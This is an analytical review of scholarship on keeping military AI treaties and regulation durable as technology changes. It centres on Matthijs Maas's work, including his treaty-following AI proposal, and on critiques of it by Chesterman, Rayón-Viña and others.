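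The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, but it is a useful test of technology neutrality. In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, Ojanen describes how the European Commission and Parliament wanted a general definition of AI that would cover future systems. EU governments and the AI industry preferred a narrower one centred on machine learning, which would have given companies more legal certainty, but the broad definition prevailed.

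Technology neutrality was not enough to keep the EU's AI Act from becoming outdated. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its intended use, which seemed neutral because the rules did not depend on how a system worked. Then ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, and the language models behind such products had no single intended use. Lawmakers added rules specifically for general-purpose models, including stricter duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ojanen concludes that these departures from neutrality probably made the law more durable, since it would already have been outdated without them.

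This finding weakens the idea that general wording is always safer. The original proposal did not name a technique, but it still relied on an assumption about technology, that each system has an identifiable purpose. A treaty on "weapons" that select and attack targets may rely on a similar assumption, that the important decisions take place inside the weapon.

The compute threshold in the AI Act can become outdated, as fixed numbers usually do, but the Commission can change it without a new law unless the Parliament or the member governments object. A specific rule that officials can revise quickly may last as well as a broad one. Ojanen sees a democratic drawback in both vague provisions and easy revisions, because they shift political choices to officials and to the private bodies that write technical standards. With military AI, those choices would probably shift to defence ministries,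 which have their own interest in how they are made.

Maas supports neutrality only within limits. According to Chesterman, Maas is sceptical in his 2025 book of bans on particular AI techniques, because the techniques often also have civilian uses or do not correspond to an identifiable harm, and he prefers to focus on capabilities. A rule about capabilities does not depend on how engineers achieve them, so it should outlast a ban on a technique. But someone still has to measure the capability and decide how much is too much. By contrast, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* deliberately ties its definition to modern AI, which makes the category easier for engineers to apply but more likely to need revision.

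### Criticism of fixed and of reactive rules

Some scholars doubt that any fixed text can keep up with AI. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) contrast the "rigid one-and-done provisions" of traditional regulation with an approach in which governance and AI evolve together. They point to the rapid development and wide range of uses of systems that generate text and images. Their argument also applies to military AI because it increasingly relies on the same models.

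This is a fair criticism of anyone who hopes to write a permanent rule, but it applies to only part of Maas's idea, which included adaptive rules from the start. The abstract of his 2025 book, in the Institute for Law & AI's *OUP Book*, warns that many approaches to AI governance "will be too static unless they adapt". The name "innovation-proof" is perhaps unfortunate, since it suggests a rule that never needs to change.

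The adaptive part of the definition faces the opposite objection. *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejects the idea that regulators can find appropriate norms by reacting to the latest AI capabilities. If regulators wait to see what a system can do, they learn where the red lines should have been only after armed forces have started using it. The discussion then turns from who is responsible to how to manage the risk.

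The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the worst of both problems, because its ban covered Novichok before anyone listed it, and its members could still update the lists afterwards. They could do so partly because no single government could veto the change, whereas any government can veto a change in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

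## How the idea was taken up and criticised

After 2019 Maas widened his question from military AI to AI in general. In April 2021 he presented his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*. In an online forum post, he described its subject as how to govern a changing technology in a changing world, with governance systems that may themselves change. Two years after submitting the thesis, he thought most of its analysis had held up at least "functionally well". He asked readers to point out claims that had not, because he was about to rewrite the thesis as a book.

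Oxford University Press published that book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, in September 2025, and it is free to read online. It has more than 600 pages and over 3,000 footnotes. Military AI is now one of its three subjects, alongside civilian AI and "advanced" AI, the most capable systems, whose misuse or failure could cause harm on a much larger scale.

### The book's three lenses

Maas examines these subjects through three "lenses", which he calls sociotechnical change, governance disruption and regime complexity.

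In *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Rayón-Viña (2026) explains that Maas divides AI into four layers: techniques (algorithms and methods), capabilities (the functions they produce), applications (uses of those capabilities in a particular field) and impacts (the resulting changes in behaviour, social relations and power). Maas advises regulators to focus on sociotechnical change, meaning the changes in how people behave and organise themselves that a technology makes possible, rather than on the model or machine itself. He had made a similar case in "Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

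Targeting software shows why the choice of layer matters:

| Layer | Example in targeting software | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | A neural network trained on drone footage | Ban that kind of network | Engineers can switch to another kind |
| Capability | Recognising people in video | Limit how well military software may do this | The limit also affects search and rescue |
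| Application | Ranking people as targets | Require a legal review of all software with this use | Armies can conceal the use |
| Impact | Officers spend less time on each strike | Set a minimum time for each approval | Outsiders cannot easily check compliance |

Maas also distinguishes six kinds of problem that might justify a rule: ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, shared benefits and disruption of governance. The distinction helps regulators choose a remedy. If targeting software mistakes farmers for soldiers, better testing may solve the problem. If two rival systems drive each other towards war, the problem is structural, and testing either one alone will not solve it. The 2019 typology classified how a new capability can upset existing rules, but did not by itself identify which capabilities most needed regulators' attention.

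Governance disruption is the direct successor to that typology. Maas now divides it into development, displacement and destruction. In governance development, AI exposes a gap or grey area and the law has to evolve. In governance destruction, an existing regime erodes, which can happen because political interests block reform or because legal concepts do not fit the technology. Rayón-Viña gives the example of cyberweapons, which lack the clear physical signatures that arms control has usually relied on. People can also use AI to attack the law deliberately, for example by exploiting the weaknesses of multilateral institutions.

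The old categories of direct and indirect disruption describe how a technology causes problems for a rule. They overlap with the new categories of development and destruction, which describe what then happens to the law. A gap in a definition, for example, is direct disruption. It leads to development if states fill it, and may lead to destruction if they leave it open until nobody takes the rule seriously. Because the same technical change can lead to either outcome, the book's version gives more weight to politics.

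The main addition is displacement, in which AI automates or replaces an established legal practice. In *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, Maas (2021) describes three ways this could happen. AI could help write rules and settle disputes, it could monitor and enforce compliance, or it could replace some law with technical controls on behaviour. For instance, a weapon that cannot fire at the coordinates of hospitals could replace a treaty rule against attacking them. Maas thinks automation could repair conflicts between legal regimes, but that some states could also use it as an "asymmetric weapon" against the legal order.

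Regime complexity means that several institutions with overlapping mandates govern the same subject. Military AI is an example, since governments discuss it in the CCW, at the UN General Assembly and at separate summits. Defenders say such arrangements allow experiments, while critics answer that powerful states can take each issue to whichever forum suits them. Rayón-Viña places Maas among the defenders. That is a firmer position than he took with Cihon and Kemp in 2020, when they concluded that the details of an institution's design mattered more than centralisation.

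Through this lens, governance can be innovation-proof even if one treaty becomes outdated, as long as another institution covers the new technology. But this only works if that institution can make effective rules, and the summits on military AI have produced only declarations. Chesterman finds this part of the book interesting but very optimistic, at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest.

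### Capabilities and the 2019 warning

Maas's preference for rules about capabilities over bans on techniques fits only partly with his 2019 warning. A rule about a capability can still apply when engineers find a new way to achieve it, but the 2019 article also dealt with armed forces finding new uses for AI.

The Geneva draft already defines LAWS by capability, so its definition should still apply after many changes in technique, but it leaves out targeting software. A rule can therefore follow Maas's later advice and still be bypassed in the way he warned about earlier.

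Regulators could avoid this by examining a wide range of capabilities before choosing which to regulate. According to Chesterman, Maas does something like this for military AI, sorting emerging applications by whether they are "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant" and comparing them with past subjects of arms control. Capabilities suit that kind of survey but are often less suitable for the final rule, because armed forces can use the same capability for both harmless and dangerous work. The advice to regulate the changes a technology brings about is closer to the 2019 warning. For example, a rule on how much time and information an officer needs before approving a strike would apply regardless of which software proposed the strike.

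Chesterman also reports that red lines have historically worked better than bans on techniques, but that negotiators must first specify the harm they want to prevent. For military AI, the book considers whether a network of experts could first define new norms within small, like-minded groups. Chesterman objects that this takes time that the rest of the world might not have.

### Treaties that AI agents would follow

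Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) develop one form of displacement in detail in *Treaty-Following AI*. They discuss AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and then pursue a goal largely on their own. They propose that states build agents that obey their operators unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, the agent would check its plan against the treaty's text and refuse to continue if it found a violation.

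The proposal is mainly about compliance, but three parts of it affect how long a treaty can last. In the most original part, negotiators would write detailed rules for technologies that do not exist yet, each taking effect only under specified conditions. This could work because agents can search very long documents. A treaty might state, for example, that once software can plan an entire air campaign, a second official must approve each day's targets. The treaty would then adapt without a new vote. But negotiators can only write conditions for developments they think of, and Maas complained in 2019 that they were considering the wrong ones. He and Olasunkanmi also accept that longer texts can introduce new ambiguities and that some governments lack the diplomats to negotiate them.

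They also want treaties to state their purposes clearly, so that an agent that finds a loophole in the specific limits has grounds to reject it. This resembles the purpose-based definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The third part is a tribunal with authority to interpret the treaty as circumstances change. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, and agents would follow its decisions. Without it, agents might remain tied to a text written at one particular moment. But its rulings could also move the treaty away from what its members intended, and some might leave.

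Maas and Olasunkanmi think current agents are probably still too unreliable for this, and have in mind the more capable ones they expect in the near to medium term. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, identifies a "technical gap" in the proposal's assumption that an AI system can reflect on legal issues and decide to refuse an illegal action. Even if it can, other governments would need to know that a state was not running unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre.

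Better compliance would not close gaps in what a treaty covers, since an agent could perfectly obey a treaty on autonomous weapons and still rank people as targets.

### Citations and influence

Two of the clearest academic citations of the 2019 article are in papers Maas co-wrote. Cihon, Maas and Kemp cited it in 2020 when discussing brittleness. *Bridging the Gap* lists it directly after an essay by Rebecca Crootof on treaties and new technologies. The list appears to be in order of citation, so the two works probably support the same or neighbouring points. These citations show that Maas kept using the idea, but they are not evidence that other scholars adopted it.

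*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Jonas Tallberg and five colleagues in Sweden, is an independent source that cites both of Maas's 2019 articles. Its text cites the one on innovation-proof governance once, to support a remark that the CCW expert group's work was probably the largest single negotiation on AI apart from the EU's AI Act. Tallberg and his colleagues do not discuss innovation-proof governance or the typology of disruption.

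They make more use of the other article, on lessons from nuclear weapons, citing it four times, including for the argument that institutions could slow the spread of military AI. They also describe Maas's doctoral thesis as a "pioneering effort" to study AI governance as a web of overlapping rules. His later, broader work therefore influenced them more clearly than the 2019 article on innovation-proof rules did.

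*Treaty-Following AI* has begun to attract its own citations. *Mind The Gap* discusses it at some length. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists it among later work on AI systems that obey the law, but this is weak evidence of wider interest because LawAI employs Maas and published the paper.

No government submission is publicly known to have relied on the article, and no negotiator is publicly known to have credited it with a change to a draft. Either would be better evidence of influence on policy than citations, which would not show it. The General Assembly later asked for states' views on military AI beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems, as Maas would have wanted. But governments had other reasons to do so, including the use of targeting software in recent wars and the summits that were already discussing military AI more broadly.

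### The missing architect

Chesterman mainly criticises Maas for separating the design of institutions from the distribution of power. He notes that the 600-page book discusses architectures without mentioning an architect. He also counts more than 400 uses of the word "we", many of them in statements about what "we" should do. States, international bodies and technology companies have different kinds of power and may have little reason to pursue the same goal.

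Chesterman thinks Maas's largest omission is the shift of power to private companies. A few firms decide which frontier models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. Maas acknowledges a "strong private sector dynamic", but Chesterman says Maas treats companies mainly as participants in institutions run by states and discusses regulatory capture only briefly.

A dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, a private company, shows how this matters for military AI. Shortly after the book came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the military not to use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance, limits that no treaty on military AI contains.

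Chesterman does not claim that states have become powerless. US export controls on advanced chips have restricted who can build frontier systems. But state policy can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration also introduced controls on the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), but the next administration declined to enforce them.

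The book only partly answers this criticism. Chesterman suggests that Maas could defend studying the technology rather than the people and corporations behind it. That defence would explain the omission, but it would not help a government that needs a company's cooperation. Maas also criticises the pessimism of people who think AI's future is too speculative or too inevitable for meaningful decisions. On his blog, criticalmaas, he adds that governance can work without a single worldwide treaty and that the political limits on regulating technology have shifted before. These are reasonable answers to people who think international governance is impossible, but they leave open who would create the new institutions and why.

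*Treaty-Following AI* goes a little further on companies, suggesting that a treaty could oblige member states to regulate private agents, or that companies could agree on common limits for their own agents. It leaves most questions about private companies for later work.

Chesterman also argues that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis. The United Nations came out of the Second World War, and the taboo against chemical weapons owes much to their use in the First. He accepts that states sometimes act sooner, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Still, his examples pose a problem for adaptive governance, because governments may be unwilling to use a treaty's procedure for updating its rules until a disaster occurs.

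### Skills and incentives

Rayón-Viña praises the book's framework but doubts that many public administrations could apply it. Officials would need to trace how a technique leads to social changes, identify the kind of problem involved and coordinate with other departments. Many governments lack the specialised staff to do this. Maas expects networks of experts to help, but Rayón-Viña says the book does not explain in detail how governments would build these skills or who would fund and oversee the work.

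She also finds little about incentives. Maas says less about why organisations that benefit from opaque systems, or from technology that moves faster than the law, would accept limits on themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* contains one possible reason for states. If a government's agents might break a treaty without orders, other governments may assume that it ordered the violation. A government that intends to comply would therefore benefit from agents that demonstrably cannot break the treaty. This argument gives no such motive to a government that wants to keep the option of breaking it.

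The criticism about power also applies to the 2019 article, because it too dealt with rules between states. The importance of companies was already visible in 2018, when Google said after employee protests that it would not renew its Project Maven contract. However, most military AI at the time depended less on a few general-purpose models, so leaving companies out was easier to defend than it is in a book from 2025.

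Rayón-Viña's point about skills applies less strongly to the article, because its distinction between direct and indirect disruption is much simpler than the book's framework, and a small foreign ministry could use it. But keeping adaptive rules up to date would still require technical staff. In military AI, many people with the necessary knowledge work for armed forces or their suppliers, which have an interest in the result.

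The objection about incentives is the most damaging. Maas's category of indirect disruption helps explain why states might abandon an existing rule, but not why a state with an advantage in military AI would agree to a rule designed to keep restricting it as the technology improves. Such a state may find a treaty attractive mainly because its narrow definition leaves out new systems.
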